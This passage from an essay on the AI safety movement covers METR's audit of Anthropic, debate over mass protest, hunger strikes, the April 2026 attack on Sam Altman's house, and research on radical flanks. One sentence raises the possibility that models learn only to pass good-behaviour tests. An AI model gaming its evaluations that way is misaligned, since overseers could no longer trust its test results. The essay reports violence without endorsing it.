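In a second document that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It disagreed with the company on one point, as it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

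With wider access, METR saw better evidence but its readers saw less of it. In October METR had seen one document, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review. In November METR had seen much more, including a lot of commercially valuable material, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had persuaded METR. Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, since helping competitors go faster could make AI more dangerous. But the company also benefits from keeping this information secret, and outsiders cannot judge how much of it had to stay private.

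In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom have desks in the shared research center where METR works. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not legally audit it. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

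METR's published criticisms are evidence against the idea that it only lends Anthropic credibility. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because activists on the ACTG's committees had votes, whereas METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot delay a model or order the company to hand over a document.

Cotra raises a problem that would remain even if METR were completely independent. An auditor needs clear claims to check and accepted ways of checking them, and research on whether AI might escape human control has neither. Companies report how their models do on tests of good behavior, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. She argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on private judgment, so companies should make their evidence public. On this view, the November redactions were a serious loss even if METR's conclusions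 were honest.

### Would a mass movement help?

The writer Anton Leicht has made the best-known case against building a popular movement for AI safety. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Crowds would rally around simple demands that make poor policy, such as a ban on new data centers, and politicians would learn to associate careful organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters." Leicht also fears that a broad coalition would eventually drop the risk of extinction from its agenda.

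Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, agrees. He expects that an alliance with the wider opposition to AI would be taken over by people who understand the problem poorly, and cites the argument about data centers' water use as an example.

Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, calls this attitude "anti-politics." He says Congress will pass AI legislation anyway, and the groups that organize voters will shape it. The industry is already active in politics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, had raised $140 million by April 2026, by its own account. People in AI safety are unlikely to match that sum, but they might organize more voters.

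A 2025 survey by Seismic found that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. This supports Leicht's fear that a popular movement would lose interest in extinction. The other side can also use the survey, because it suggests that people who care mainly about extinction are too few to achieve much alone.

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, argues for a movement with many different parts. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote its 2025 report on AI, says the climate movement benefited from what she calls strategic and tactical diversity. Some groups tried to change how everyone thought about the climate, while others worked on a single local campaign, bought shares in energy companies or ran candidates for office. They disagreed about a lot, but all wanted to limit global warming.

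AI campaigners have no such common goal. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, residents have fought data centers, and researchers publish papers on superintelligence, but these groups are not obviously on the same side. Rogers suggests they could meet regularly to look for a shared aim, though she is unsure they would find one.

Protesters worry about polarization too. De Simone says that climate change became a partisan issue in the United States and that AI must avoid this "at all costs." PauseAI US therefore accepts people with any concern about AI as long as they support its proposals, and tries to appeal to both parties. Leicht would probably reply that a group cannot control polarization once a movement becomes large.

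AI safety activists have mostly looked to movements other than AIDS activism for precedents. In 2023, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel recommended the climate movement's methods, and Miller has pointed to the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. No widely known published work seems to compare AI safety with ACT UP or TAG.

### Hunger strikes

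In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. They included Reichstadter, the Stop AI founder, and Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. Activists in India also joined. Climate activists had used hunger strikes to pressure governments, but these strikes targeted the companies.

Trazzi had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. He thought a company would feel pressure only from people who came every day and were "actually being annoying." He later organized the March 2026 protest, which asked chief executives to commit to a pause if all the others did. The demand is modest because a company can agree to it without slowing down until its competitors do. Transformer suggested that such a hedged request could draw only a limited number of people.

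### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a reported threat from someone connected with Stop AI. Stop AI said a senior member had said he was renouncing nonviolence and had assaulted another member, who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group condemned him and said it had warned the police and the AI companies. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding, but the man had helped organize a PauseAI protest in 2024.

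The more serious attack came on April 10, 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco between three and four in the morning. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Within two days police also arrested two people for shooting at the house. The two reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama and were released while the investigation continued.

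Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. This ties him only weakly to the group, since anyone could post there. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and that violence was contrary to everything it stood for. People in AI safety generally condemned the attack too, but some people with no apparent connection to the field celebrated it on social media.

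Leicht's critics and supporters could both cite these events as support. They show how one person can damage the reputation of a group that barely knew him. But Transformer argues that a larger movement might reduce the danger by giving frightened and angry people something useful to do. It notes that climate activists warned of catastrophe for decades without causing many attacks on oil executives. That comparison is encouraging, but it does not show that organizing prevented violence.

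### What research on radical flanks has found

Social scientists have studied whether a movement's more confrontational members help or harm the rest, an influence they call the radical flank effect. In six experiments reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff showed people protests that differed in how extreme they were, some of which involved blocking a highway or vandalizing property. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. In all six, people supported a movement less when its protest was more extreme, and in five they also became less favorable to its cause. The dilemma is that the same protests can attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

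Those experiments measured support for the protesters themselves. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg later tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. In two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate, participants supported the moderate group more if they had also read about a radical one. Only radical tactics had this effect, not radical demands. The moderate group was described identically each time, but it seemed more reasonable by comparison.

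The two papers are compatible. A blockade by Stop AI could make people think worse of Stop AI, and perhaps of its cause, while making PauseAI look sensible.

Some evidence of this comes from outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, some of them from Social Change Lab, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change is small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so other news could explain part of it.

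Insulate Britain's effect is less certain. In 2021 its members blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. Social Change Lab nevertheless credits it with drawing much more attention to home insulation, and Rogers says that more moderate groups then won real policy changes. But energy prices were also rising steeply then, which gave newspapers and politicians another reason to talk about insulation.

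Violence seems to differ from disruption. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments, and found that armed groups fighting for the same cause did not make them more likely to succeed. Such groups may have hurt the campaigns indirectly, because fewer people took part in them. These were mass uprisings, so the finding applies only loosely to an attack by one man.

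All this research also assumes that people can tell the radicals from the moderates. In Simpson's experiments, participants read clear descriptions of two separate groups. Someone who saw the news in April 2026 might have learned that the man accused of attacking Altman's house had posted on PauseAI's server, but not that PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.
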